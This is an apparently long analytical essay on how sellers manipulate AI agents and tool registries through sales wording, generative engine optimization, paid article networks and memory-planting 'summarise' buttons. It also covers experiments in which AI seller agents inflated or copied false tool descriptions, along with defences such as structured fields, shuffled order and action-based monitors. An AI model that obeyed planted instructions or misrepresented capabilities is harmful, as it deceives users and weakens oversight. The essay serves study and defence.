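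A dishonest tool vendor could use either method, because its own server supplies the tool's description whenever an agent's software fetches it. The server could send a modest description to a registry's scanner and a different one to agents, or change the description a month after the scan. Neither trick depends on persuasive text, so an agent that was no longer swayed by praise would still be exposed.

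Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. It linked 602 million of the ads to scams. Blocked ads rose by 63 percent in a year while suspended accounts fell by 36 percent, according to EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers*. Google attributes much of the change to its Gemini models. It says they now judge an ad's intent well enough that wrongful suspensions have fallen by 80 percent. If that is right, Google has made fewer of these mistakes without simply becoming more lenient.

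The figures don't show how many bad ads got through. Google reports that it stopped over 99 percent before anyone saw them, but that counts only the ads it caught. Up to 83 million of those ran before Google stopped them, and nobody can count the ones it never caught. A rise in blocked ads could mean better detection, more attempts or both. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them* says that scammers now use AI tools to create deceptive ads at scale, so more attempts are probably part of the reason.

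### When the platform profits from a yes

A reviewer can also be lenient because it makes money from what it approves. In November 2025 Reuters published an investigation, based on internal documents, of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects the reporting, which won a Pulitzer. In late 2024 Meta had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It had also estimated that its users saw 15 billion scam ads a day.

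Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems put the probability of fraud at 95 percent or higher, according to PPC Land. It charged suspects below that threshold higher prices to discourage them. If Meta's systems accurately rated 100 advertisers as 90 percent likely to be frauds, about 90 would be frauds, and all 100 could keep advertising at a higher price. Some caution is reasonable, because a ban can ruin an honest business. But Meta earned money when it wrongly approved an advertiser and lost money when it wrongly refused one, while its users bore most of the harm from the wrong approvals.

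The expected fines were too small to deter Meta. AML Intelligence reports that, according to the company's documents, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, while the scam ads with the greatest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. The anti-fraud team could not take actions that would reduce ad revenue by more than 0.15 percent, according to a summary of the Reuters story, *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*. In a follow-up that December, Reuters reported that Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, and that nearly a fifth of this came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, according to Meta's own documents (covered in Fortune, 2025).

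Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents present "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". The company called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" but declined to give a better one, according to Which? (2025). It also said that it had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025 and that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 15 months. Reports could have fallen because there were fewer scams, because the scams had become harder to recognise, or because people had given up reporting them.

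Even if the true share of revenue was well below 10 percent, the documents are good evidence that Meta weighed enforcement against income. A company that ran a tool registry and took a cut of every booking would face the same temptation, as would an assistant's maker if sellers paid it. Either would have a financial reason to approve the travel company's persuasive calendar request.

### From search results to AI answers

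Website owners' competition for high positions in search results has already moved to AI, where the aim is to have the model use their page. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) named this practice *generative engine optimization*, which means changing a page so that it features more in the answers an AI system writes from several web sources.

One of the paper's measures of visibility is the share of an answer's words that cite a source. If 50 words of a 200-word answer cite a hotel's website, the hotel scores 25 percent. Another version gives more weight to sentences near the beginning. The researchers had a language model rewrite web pages in nine ways and tested the results with GPT-3.5 on questions from a set of 10,000. The best methods raised visibility by up to 40 percent, which would take a source from 20 percent of an answer to 28 percent. On Perplexity, a commercial AI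 search service, the increase was up to 37 percent.

Adding citations, quotations and statistics worked particularly well. Careful readers want these if they are genuine, so they are a reasonable signal, as links were in 1998. But anyone can now use a language model to produce imitations with very little effort.

Later work automated the search for better wording. *E-GEO (2025)* compared 15 hand-written rules for rewriting product descriptions with a program that improved its own rewriting instructions. The program easily outperformed the rules and repeatedly arrived at a similar strategy, which worked across products and five AI engines. When the researchers added a short warning about questionable content to the engines' instructions, overt manipulation hurt sellers more than it helped them, and the program drifted towards ordinary prose. This result is encouraging for such a simple defence,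 though the warning doesn't address subtler wording.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, found a business selling this kind of influence in China. They paid a vendor to publish two articles about a company that didn't exist. Starting from the accounts that published these, they searched for others promoting the same clients at the same times, and eventually identified 3,755. The 1,985 accounts they analysed had published about 466,000 promotional articles. Most clients sold ordinary goods, such as skincare and bicycles. The typical account on the video platform Bilibili had only nine followers, but the articles needed few human readers because they were meant for AI assistants to find.

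The researchers then put buyers' questions to nine assistants from China and the United States. Between 4.5 and 20 percent of the web pages the assistants cited came from the network, depending on how strictly the researchers attributed them. The higher figure includes some genuine coverage of the clients. In a separate set of questions, the network's client appeared in 52 percent of the answers and the leading brand in the category appeared in 68 percent.

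It is unclear whether the clients got what they paid for. An answer was much more likely to name a client when it cited a page naming that client, but some clients were already well known, and clients that published more articles weren't named more often. Nobody tested how the assistants would have answered without the articles.

The network also adapted when it attracted attention. In March 2026 a national television programme showed a service getting assistants to recommend a fictitious product, and used ranked lists as its example. Ranked lists fell from 50 percent of the network's promotional articles on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18 percent by September 2026. The campaign for one bicycle brand kept using them through the summer, then dropped most of them within days, around the time a Chinese regulator published a bulletin about such marketing. The timing doesn't prove evasion, since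 clients may have wanted something different. But a filter trained on the ranked lists of 2025 would have missed much of what replaced them. The accounts still posted about the same clients in the same weeks and copied each other's titles, often within an hour. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend looking for coordination between accounts instead of judging articles one at a time.

On 15 May 2026, Google added attempts to manipulate "generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam. PPC Land (2026) describes the change as a clarification that existing rules apply to AI answers. Sites that break the rules can drop in the rankings or disappear from the results. The change applies to Google Search, not to what a seller writes for someone's personal assistant.

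Some companies have gone beyond writing for the assistant and tried to change what it remembers. Microsoft (2026) examined web buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft collected, the request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. This is prompt injection with a lasting effect, because the assistant may treat the planted note as the user's own preference in later conversations. Microsoft found 50 such requests from 31 companies over 60 days in links that passed through email. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products.

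All 31 were real businesses, and ready-made software for adding the buttons was freely available. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and it reports that their effect varied between assistants and that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked. Still, the finding suggests that legitimate businesses, as well as criminals, will try to manipulate agents. A marketing department may see the button as a small extension of what it already does for search.

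### How far the comparison carries over to agents

Judging by the history of search, requesters will probably fake whichever signal agents reward, ordinary companies will do it as well as fraudsters, and each fix will work only for a while. Whether other lessons from search apply depends on how agents differ from search engines.

Google could study spam because it had copies of the pages, and Tang and colleagues could map a network of 3,755 accounts because every article was public. A registry can likewise inspect listings, but the travel company's request for a calendar appears in a private exchange between its server and one woman's assistant. The company that makes the assistant might see many such exchanges if it keeps records and users allow it to look. A user who runs an agent on her own computer may be the only defender with a copy. The travel company sees every request it has made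 and every answer, so it may know more about which requests get approved than any defender does.

When Google changes its ranking, the change reaches everyone who searches, but no one can update all agents at once. A model's maker can retrain it, but some companies will keep using an older or cheaper version, and downloaded copies stay the same until their users replace them. This variety should also make agents harder to manipulate. One of the complaints that Dash collected in 2011 made a similar case about search, comparing Google to a monoculture, in which a parasite adapted to one plant can spread through the whole field, and arguing that a mixture of search engines would make spam more expensive. In the ToolTweak experiments, wording that fooled one model often had much less effect on another. But *E-GEO* found a strategy that carried over between five engines, so variety isn't a reliable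 defense.

Requesters can change their wording far faster than publishers could build link farms. A publisher had to wait for Google to notice a change and rank the page again, and Google's updates took up to two weeks to roll out. An agent answers in seconds, and software can write a new request for each agent. Defenders can speed up too, and by the end of 2025 Google was reviewing most of its text search ads as soon as advertisers submitted them. But an instant review only catches what the reviewer already knows how to recognise, and the requester learns just as quickly whether the request passed.

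The comparison with search spam is too pessimistic about claims that a machine can check. Google would have to buy a product to find out whether a review of it is honest, but a registry can check whether a weather tool provides a 30-day forecast by requesting one, as often as daily and at almost no cost. Search engines have never had such a good test for most of what they rank, and it could make false claims about a tool's functions much less profitable than review spam. However, a server may detect the test and return better results during it, as a cloaked website does, or its behaviour may change later. Running the travel app would also show that it finds flights, but not what the company does with a user's calendar.

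On the other hand, users are less likely to notice when an agent has been fooled than when a search engine or ad reviewer has. Someone who lands on a spam page can see that it's useless and go back, and people who lose money to a scam ad may report it. Google acted on four times as many user reports about ads in 2025 as the year before. Platforms rely heavily on these complaints to find what their automated checks have missed. The user of a gatekeeper agent doesn't see the listing, the request or the tools that the agent passed over. Microsoft warns that even users who suspected their assistant of bias wouldn't know how to check. If the flight to Lisbon is overpriced, the woman may find out from a friend who paid less, but she would see no sign during the trip that the travel company had read her March appointments.

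## When agent markets produce an arms race

Publishers who bought links competed with other publishers for rank and with Google, which tried to ignore the links. Apps that want agents' approval can end up in both kinds of contest.

In a *race among sellers*, several requesters compete for the same approval. If the maker of a weather tool wins picks by praising it, rival makers lose those picks and can win them back the same way. This can go on even if the agents never change. In a *race between requesters and gatekeepers*, whoever runs the agents notices that some wording wins approvals it shouldn't, and changes the model or its instructions. Requesters then look for wording that works on the changed agent. This race doesn't require rivals, since the travel company would want the woman's calendar even if no other company sold flights.

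### What a race needs

Sellers have reason to race if four things are true:

1. Approval earns them something.
2. Wording affects how often agents approve.
3. Sellers can find out which wording works.
4. Finding and using it costs less than it earns.

A race with gatekeepers needs two more:

5. Gatekeepers change in response to tuned requests.
6. Requesters can then find new wording that works.

Shops, booking services and vendors that charge per call clearly make money when agents approve their requests. A hobbyist who shares a free tool may earn nothing from approval, and many published tools don't seem to be competing for anything. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) picked 400 servers at random from a large group in the official registry that run on the user's own computer. Of these, 150 failed to start, not counting those that needed a password or key.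 Developers who haven't noticed that their server is broken probably aren't testing which wording gets requests approved.

There is strong evidence that wording affects which tools models choose, and weaker evidence that it affects whether they approve releasing data. The effect also varies between models, and their age alone doesn't explain the differences. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) found that wildly exaggerated plugin descriptions swayed the models it tested, but merely favourable ones did not. The small models that Wang tested two years later responded to ordinary praise.

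Sellers that send many requests can easily learn which wording gets approved. Those that send few can pay to test their wording on the same model the agents use, or copy successful rivals.

Tuning is cheap. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) cites experiments in which manipulating AI search results cost about $15, $50 or $450 in model fees, depending on the provider. If the affected searches bring a seller $1,000 in profit, even $450 is less than half of that. Rewriting a tool's description costs much less. For *Toolflation*, Tang and colleagues paid between a tenth of a cent and 13 cents each time a seller's AI agent considered a rewrite. Removal from a directory would cost a vendor far more, but that risk deters only vendors who expect to get caught.

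### What praise is worth when rivals praise too

Wang explains with a simple model why vendors would add praise even if it does them no good as a group. Suppose two equally good weather tools share a registry, and an agent picks each with a probability proportional to its listing's appeal. A plain listing has an appeal of 1 and a praised one κ. In the experiments with GPT-5.4-nano, stacked praise multiplied a tool's odds of selection by about 23, so κ is about 23. A vendor that praises its tool while its rival doesn't gets 23 / (23 + 1), or about 96 percent, of the picks.

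| Vendor's listing | Its share if the rival's listing is plain | Its share if the rival's listing has praise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 4% |
| Praised | 96% | 50% |

Whatever the rival does, praise gains the vendor 46 percentage points, or 0.92 of its fair share of 50 percent. Praise is therefore profitable if it costs less than 0.92 of what a fair share earns. If a fair share brings in $1,000 a month, the vendor should be willing to spend up to $920 a month on praise. But its rival reasons the same way, and when both add praise, each still gets 50 percent and has the added expense. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off.

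With N tools, the most that praise can cost, as a fraction of a fair share, before a vendor would do better to drop it while all its rivals keep it is

(κ − 1)(N − 1) / (κ(N − 1) + 1).

For ten tools and a κ of 23, this is about 0.95. If one vendor dropped its praise while the other nine kept theirs, its share would fall from 10 percent to about half a percent.

The value of κ is uncertain. Wang calculated it after seeing the data, and the estimate for nano was about 5 when the tool came first in the list, 130 when it came second, and about 6 on the tasks held back for a final check. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 10 in the main experiments and about 5 on the held-back tasks. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact number, because even with a κ of 5, praise is worthwhile in a two-tool registry unless it costs more than two-thirds of a fair share.

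A more resistant agent doesn't remove the dilemma either. In the exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the promoted tool by odds of only 1.4 to 1 at one level of sales text. If κ is 1.4, a vendor with a fair share worth $1,000 would still gain by spending up to about $170 on that text, far more than it would cost to write. Another level backfired, and Claude picked the promoted tool in only 29 percent of trials. An agent that reliably penalised praise would reverse the incentive, as would a registry that removed praise before agents could read it.

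In this model, the user loses very little. The tools are equally good, so it doesn't matter to her which one the agent picks, and she pays for the race only if vendors pass on the cost. The total number of picks is also fixed in the model, however much the vendors praise themselves.

### When manipulation shrinks the market

Nestaas and colleagues built web pages for invented cameras and books, added prompt injections to some, and asked two AI search services, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, for recommendations. Without the injections, Bing Copilot recommended the invented cameras 34 percent of the time when they competed with real ones from companies such as Nikon and Fujifilm. With the injections, the figure rose to 59 percent, about the same as for the real cameras.

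The researchers then had four invented products compete and varied how many of their pages contained an injection. An honest seller would have gained by adding one, however many others already had. But when several sellers did so, all of them got fewer recommendations than if none had. With Claude 3 Opus as its model, Perplexity often refused to recommend anything after reading several manipulated pages.

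Sellers could also sabotage each other. In up to a quarter of trials, an injection on one page got Bing to cite only a chosen news site and leave out its competitors, even though the page belonged to none of them. In most successful cases, Bing didn't mention the page containing the injection, so a victim would have had trouble finding out who was to blame.

These success rates are out of date, since the services and models are from 2024 and Microsoft told the researchers that it was adding protections to Bing. The incentive to manipulate will probably remain, because it depends only on manipulation working some of the time.

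Sellers who meet in the same market every month might avoid manipulating the AI agent for fear that their rivals would do the same from then on. Hu works out when that fear is enough to deter them. In the model, two sellers split a market equally as long as neither manipulates the agent. Manipulation costs c, as a share of one month's total sales, and succeeds with probability p. If both sellers succeed, the market they split is worth only a fraction β of its former value, because the agent's answers get worse. Once one seller manipulates the agent, both do so in every later month.

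Suppose p is 0.5, c is 0.1 and β is 0.4. A seller that cheats earns 0.65 in the first month instead of 0.5, a gain of 0.15. In each later month it earns 0.325 instead of 0.5, a loss of 0.175. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the seller cares about the future. Restraint lasts only if it values next month's profit, relative to this month's, at no less than

(p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²),

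which here is 0.46. If the cost of manipulation falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the threshold rises to 0.74. Cheap AI-written text therefore makes restraint harder to sustain.

Hu also finds that making manipulation less effective can weaken sellers' restraint. If manipulation costs nothing, the threshold is 0.65 when it works 90 percent of the time and 0.85 when it works 30 percent of the time. A permanent fight between sellers does less damage when manipulation works less often, so the threat of one deters them less. Limiting the success rate can also have no effect if sellers already do best with manipulation that works less often than the limit allows. But these results concern sellers' temptation to cheat, and users may still be better off if more sellers try to manipulate their agents but far fewer succeed.

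The model assumes that each seller can see whether the other has cheated. That is roughly true of public listings but not of private requests, such as the one for the woman's calendar. A two-seller model also makes restraint look easier than it would be in a registry, where any one of hundreds of rivals could start the arms race. Newcomers have less to lose, and there are many of them. According to Afsar, the official MCP registry grew from 16,548 servers to 24,135 in 39 days in the summer of 2026.

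### Claims that cost nothing to make

A listing is a clear example of what economists call *cheap talk*, statements that a speaker can make freely and the listener can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still convey some information. In its model, a better-informed sender writes to a receiver, whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by behaving differently, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

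Suppose, for example, that a travel app needs between 0 and 30 days of calendar data, with every amount equally likely, and only the app knows how much. The agent wants to share exactly that amount, but the app wants three days more. Each one's loss grows with the square of the difference between the amount shared and the amount it wants. The agent can't trust an exact figure, because the app would always add three days.

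The app can, however, credibly say whether it needs more or less than 9 days. The agent then shares the middle of the range the app reports, either 4.5 or 19.5 days. An app that needs exactly 9 days would like 12, which is 7.5 days from both amounts. An app that needs less prefers the smaller amount, and one that needs more prefers the larger, so no app has a reason to lie. If the app wanted at least 7.5 days more than it needed, nothing it said would be credible.

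Choosing among tools is harder because every seller wants to be picked, whatever its tool can do. Tang and colleagues point out that if a claim raises the chance of selection, all sellers will make it, so the buyer learns nothing from it. Listings are still useful because the seller's interests partly match the user's. A weather vendor usually has little to gain from being asked to book restaurants, so an agent can believe the vendor's claim that its tool forecasts the weather, but has less reason to believe that the tool does so better than its competitors.

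Sensible buyers would ignore claims that every seller makes. The agents in Wang's experiments didn't ignore praise, so sellers have more reason to use it than the theory implies.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) argues that good products may disappear when buyers can't tell them from bad ones. Suppose half the weather tools in a registry are worth $10 a month to a user and cost $7 to run, and the other half are worth $2 and cost $1. A user who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $6. The good vendors can't cover their costs, so they leave, even though their tools are worth more to users than they cost to run. Users will then pay at most $2 for the tools that remain.

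Proof can reverse the process, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981. If four tools return 12, 9, 6 and 3 kinds of data, and any vendor can prove its number for free, the vendor with 12 will do so. Buyers then assume that the other three tools return 6 on average, so the vendor with 9 gains by proving its number too. That lowers the average for the remaining two to 4.5, so the vendor with 6 does the same. Buyers can then infer from the last vendor's silence that its tool returns 3.

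This works only if buyers treat silence as a bad sign and someone can check the claims.

### Twenty markets for real tools

To test whether AI models would act on these incentives, Tang and colleagues built markets from tools on the Apify store, which sells programs that collect data from websites. They took ten popular tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram. For each platform they wrote 360 questions, each asking for one fact about one product or account, such as its rating or follower count. They ran every tool on every product or account in advance, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. The best Amazon tool could answer 92 percent of the questions, and four of the ten could answer none. An agent that picked at random would succeed 28 percent of the time.

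An AI agent represented each seller. It had its tool's original description, the inputs the tool accepted and one real example of its output, along with every rival's description and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. Its one-sentence instruction set the goal of being selected more often in the next round, allowed it to change or keep its description, and didn't mention honesty or exaggeration.

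The buyers were two programming agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, a buyer saw the ten descriptions in random order under code names and had to pick one tool. Five seller models, two buyers and two platforms made 20 markets. Each market began with a round using the vendors' own descriptions, and the sellers could rewrite them before each of the 19 rounds that followed.

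The researchers used two measures to separate dishonesty from inaccuracy. A claim was *unsupported* if the description promised a type of data that was missing from the example the seller had seen. It was *overclaimed* if the tool returned that type of data for fewer than half the products or accounts, whatever the example showed.

Descriptions promised more over time in all 20 markets. Every seller model produced claim inflation, which Tang and colleagues call toolflation, by adding some promises that the tools mostly couldn't deliver. The vendors' own Amazon descriptions averaged 0.4 overclaimed types of data. By the last five rounds, the average was between 0.9 and 1.6 with four of the seller models and 5.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Unsupported claims reached 4.7 per description with Gemini but hardly rose with the other four models, staying at 0.8 or fewer. Those four mostly added true details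 from their examples, though none of them removed the vendors' existing false claims.

The table shows how this affected the Amazon markets. The success rates are ranges across the two buyers.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Best tool's share of picks | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| The vendors | 63% | 87–89% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 91–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 83–93% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 89–94% |
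| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 87–90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 29–31% |

With DeepSeek's sellers, the best tool lost two-thirds of its picks while buyers did about as well as before, because the picks went to other capable tools. An arms race can therefore hurt the best vendor without hurting users, at least at first. But vendors have less reason to build better tools if those tools don't win more business.

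In the 16 markets without Gemini sellers across both platforms, buyers' success never ended more than 7 points below where it started, and it ended higher in 11. Much of the added detail helped buyers tell the capable tools apart.

The Gemini sellers copied each other until their descriptions were nearly interchangeable. Buyers then had little except position to distinguish the tools, and chose the first one in the list 61 to 79 percent of the time. Because the order was random, this was close to choosing at random. On Instagram, the success rate fell to 40 percent, from between 74 and 80 percent.

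One of the Amazon tools was a database of sellers' contact details, which couldn't answer any of the questions. In one market, its Gemini seller began with a fairly accurate description and got no picks. From the fourth round it described the database as a tool for collecting product data, copying an opening sentence and list of features from tools that did this, and it won up to 53 picks in a round. The seller twice went back to describing a contact database, and each time the picks stopped until it copied the product tools again. With the other four seller models and the same buyer, the database ended up with an accurate description and no picks.

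In shorter Amazon markets with Claude Code as the buyer, Tang and colleagues added a sentence telling sellers to describe only what their tools returned. With Gemini sellers, this raised buyers' success over the same rounds from 41 percent to 94 percent and cut unsupported claims from 3.9 to 0.8 per description. Telling sellers instead that their revenue depended entirely on being selected reduced success to 30 percent. Neither change made much difference to GPT-5.6 Sol.

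The collapse happened with only one seller model, so it shows that such a market can collapse, but not that it usually will. It did happen with both buyers and on both platforms, and again when the researchers repeated one of the markets twice. Some of the researchers worked at Google, which makes Gemini, so they had no obvious motive to make that model look bad.

### When the gatekeeper moves too

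The buyers in *Toolflation* stayed the same while the sellers changed, so there was no race between requesters and gatekeepers. In Zhang and Yang's simulation, the two sides took turns improving, and each improvement undid much of the other side's previous one.

A gatekeeper can try to plan in advance for how applicants will respond to its rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a game in which a decision-maker announces a rule and applicants then change their applications to satisfy it. In one example, a school notices that pupils do better when their parents own many books. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Applicants will do this only if it costs less than admission is worth to them, so the decision-maker needs to know how much each signal costs to fake.

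Suppose an agent scores requests out of 100, and that before any tuning, good requests score at least 60 and bad ones score less. Requesters are willing to pay for tuning of the presentation that adds up to 15 points. If the pass mark is 60, bad requests that start at 45 or more can get through. Raising the pass mark to 75 keeps out every bad request, since one that starts at 59 can reach only 74, and every good request can still pass. But honest companies whose requests start between 60 and 74 then have to pay for tuning that they didn't need when the pass mark was 60.

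A higher pass mark works only while presentation can add a limited number of points. If a language model can add 50 points for a few cents, no pass mark will separate good requests from bad ones, and the agent has to rely on features that are harder to change. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message with a link to harmful software. The spammer can reword the message freely, but removing the link would defeat its purpose. Similarly, the travel company can easily change its reason for wanting a calendar, but it has to request the calendar to get it. An agent that judges requests mainly by what they ask for is therefore harder to fool than one that judges them by the explanation.

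The method beat a standard classifier in a test on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, even when spammers did only a little gaming and the method relied on a rough estimate of how difficult gaming was for them.

The gatekeeper could also keep its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. An app could do this by testing different wordings and recording the answers.

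An arms race can end. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) considers a decision-maker that doesn't know what applicants want and adjusts its rule each round after seeing how they respond. If the applicants come from a stable population and the decision-maker learns well enough, it eventually settles on the best rule it could have announced at the start. Real requesters may be less predictable. After Zhang and Yang's search stopped finding better requests, Shim and colleagues came up with three kinds it had missed.

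Gatekeepers may also fail to adapt because users rarely notice the mistakes. In that case only the requesters would be improving, so there would be no arms race, but users would be worse off than if there were one.

### What could hold the race back

In the 16 *Toolflation* markets without Gemini, the rules didn't stop sellers from exaggerating, and doing so could have won them business. The restraint came from the models. That is encouraging, but vendors choose which model writes their listings and what to tell it. All ten sellers in each market used the same model, so the study doesn't show whether a seller that exaggerated would take business from nine that didn't. If it would, vendors have a reason to switch to a less honest model. Telling a model to be accurate may not always help. Tang and colleagues cite a simulation by Yang and others in which merchant agents invented product features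 even after being told to be honest.

More capable buyers would help less than one might expect. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are far stronger than the small models that were swayed by praise in Wang's experiments, yet they did hardly better than chance with Gemini sellers on Amazon. When a contact database and a real product tool have the same description, even a perfect reader can't tell them apart. A buyer that could switch tools after one failed would do much better, but the experiment didn't allow switching.

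Checking the claims would have solved most of the problem. The 600 test runs that established what all 20 tools could do cost only $8.94 in total. Apify or a similar store could publish these results beside each description, and Grossman and Milgrom's argument suggests that good vendors would welcome this. Stores still couldn't check some claims, including any promise about what happens to data after an app receives it.

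Repeat business is probably the biggest difference between these markets and real ones. The researchers deliberately hid vendors' names and usage counts, and each question began a new session, so buyers could not remember which tools had failed them. A real agent, or the company that runs it, could keep a record of failures. The contact database might then have misled each buyer once instead of dozens of times per round. A vendor that wants repeat customers also has a reason not to overpromise.

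Reputation works well only when failures are visible and vendors can't easily escape their records. An agent that requests a product's rating and gets nothing can tell at once that the tool has failed, but it gets no such signal when a travel company misuses a user's calendar. A vendor with a bad record may also be able to return under a new name.

A race among sellers therefore seems most likely in crowded commercial categories where nobody tests the tools and agents keep no record of how well the tools performed. A race over data and permissions can happen even without rivals, and testing and reputation do less to restrain it.

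### Is it happening yet?

If sellers were copying each other as the Gemini agents did, rival listings in a real registry should look increasingly alike. Afsar found no sign of this in August 2026. In the sample, 195 servers started successfully, and they offered 2,766 tools. After removing exact repeats, Afsar compared the wording of every pair and counted a tool as a near-duplicate if its text overlapped heavily with another's. Only 2.8 percent of the tools were near-duplicates, and every match was between tools on the same server.

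This is reasonable evidence that wholesale copying hadn't spread across this part of the registry, but weak evidence about competition between rivals. A random sample of 195 servers from a registry of more than 24,000 will contain few that do the same job, and the developer of a weather tool has no reason to copy a calendar tool's listing. Ten rival weather tools could have had almost identical listings, with at most one of them appearing in the sample.

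The comparison also relied on shared words, so it would have missed vendors that made the same claim in different words. It covered only servers that run on the user's computer, while commercial services such as the travel app are more likely to run on the company's computers. Afsar didn't check whether the descriptions were true. Even a complete census of this kind would have missed milder claim inflation like that in the other 16 *Toolflation* markets, where descriptions promised more than the tools delivered but remained distinct.

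How often vendors rewrite their listings may be a better sign. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers in the registry for 89 days and found that only 8.6 percent ever changed their descriptions. The AI sellers in *Toolflation* changed theirs in at least 77 percent of their turns. Most vendors clearly weren't repeatedly testing and rewriting. But 8.6 percent is more than 1,600 servers, and the most active 5 percent of servers accounted for 61 percent of the changes. Some of those vendors were probably fixing mistakes or announcing new features. If others were tuning their requests, an average across the whole registry would hardly show it.

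## Designing gatekeepers and registries so that wording counts for less

A registry or an agent's maker can defend against tuned requests without identifying them. Some defences reduce the requester's influence over what the agent reads. Others make false claims less profitable or limit the harm from a mistaken approval.

### Fields instead of sales copy

A registry can keep a vendor's prose from swaying agents by replacing it with a form that the vendor fills in, with fields such as the regions a tool covers, its maximum file size and the data it needs. Wang tried this on tasks where one tool's numeric limit was too low. The table shows how often GPT-5.4-nano picked the tool that could do the job.

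| Format of the listings | No praise | Praise for the inadequate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 84% | 49% |
| Fields | 88% | 75% |

Replacing promotional prose with fields alone raised nano's correct picks from 49 to 88 percent. Most of this gain came from weakening the praise, since nano did nearly as well with plain prose. When the sales text stayed beside the fields, the gain was about a third smaller. For GPT-5.4-mini, adding fields made no clear difference while the sales text remained, but when Wang removed that text, correct picks rose by 13 percentage points.

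Nano was still poor at converting units when limits were listed in fields. Even without sales text, it picked the right tool for the 300 MB file only 70 percent of the time. Wang suggests stating limits in the units that tasks use. The agent's software could also compare the file size with the limit itself. Once the limit is a number in a field, an ordinary program can discard the 5 MB tool before the language model sees the list.

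Vendors would probably exaggerate in the fields. A false number is easier to catch than an exaggerated adjective, but someone has to check it, which Wang didn't test. Vendors could also advertise in whatever free text remains, such as the tool's name, which is one reason OpenAI bans promotional names. The MCP Registry already limits the length of free-text fields. A form also leaves out useful features its designers didn't think of, so agents will wrongly pass over some unusual tools.

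Labels and warnings were less reliable. In exploratory tests on three kinds of consumer task, a "Sponsored" label cut the heavily promoted tool's share of picks by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models, but by only 3 in DeepSeek-V3. Most models still favoured the promoted tool despite the label. A registry can also apply such a label only if it knows that someone paid for placement, so the label doesn't cover vendors that praise their own tools without paying for placement.

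Wang also tried warning the models that some tools were commercial partners. The warning lowered the promoted tool's share by 12 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and hardly changed it in the other four models. The warning in *E-GEO* worked much better, but only against overt manipulation. A registry serves many different agents, so Wang argues that it can't rely on each one to protect itself.

Fields reduced nano's preference for a position but did not eliminate it, so list order needs its own remedy. Wang recommends randomising it. If a model picks the first of two identical tools 86 percent of the time, a fixed order gives one vendor 86 percent of the picks and the other 14. If the registry shuffles the list for each request, the model is still as biased, but each vendor gets about half the picks and neither can gain an advantage from list position.

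Shuffling doesn't help a user whose agent overlooks a better tool in second place. It also discards useful information if the registry had ranked the tools by quality. A registry could limit this loss by shuffling only tools that seem equally good. Vendors might then publish the same tool under several names to get more places in the shuffle. Under the MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy*, maintainers don't remove a server for doing the same thing as another.

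### Judging the action instead of the explanation

An app's request for data usually comes with a reason, which can be as persuasive as any listing. Anthropic's engineers faced a similar problem with the automated check in Claude Code. They wanted it to "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said", because an agent can produce a convincing excuse for a bad action. So they gave the check the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. They also withheld tool outputs, which can contain hostile text from outside.

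Suppose a file contains an instruction to post the user's secret keys to a website, and the agent tries to follow it. The check doesn't take the file as input, but it can still block the action because the user didn't ask for it.

The engineers compared this design with two others. The check missed more of the real dangerous actions in their test set when it could also read the agent's messages and the tools' replies. A version that saw only the actions missed the fewest, but it blocked things that users had clearly requested.

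The drawback of this design is lost context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user didn't name, the check can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. The woman planning her trip might have a meeting in Lisbon, and the travel app might request the meeting's address so that it can suggest a hotel nearby. An approver that never reads the app's reason may refuse a request that she would have welcomed.

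An agent's maker could restore some of the context by letting apps choose a purpose from a fixed list, each with a limit on the data it allows. "Avoid clashes", for example, would allow access only to free days. Apps would have a motive to choose whichever purpose allowed the most data, so the agent would still have to compare the chosen purpose with the user's request.

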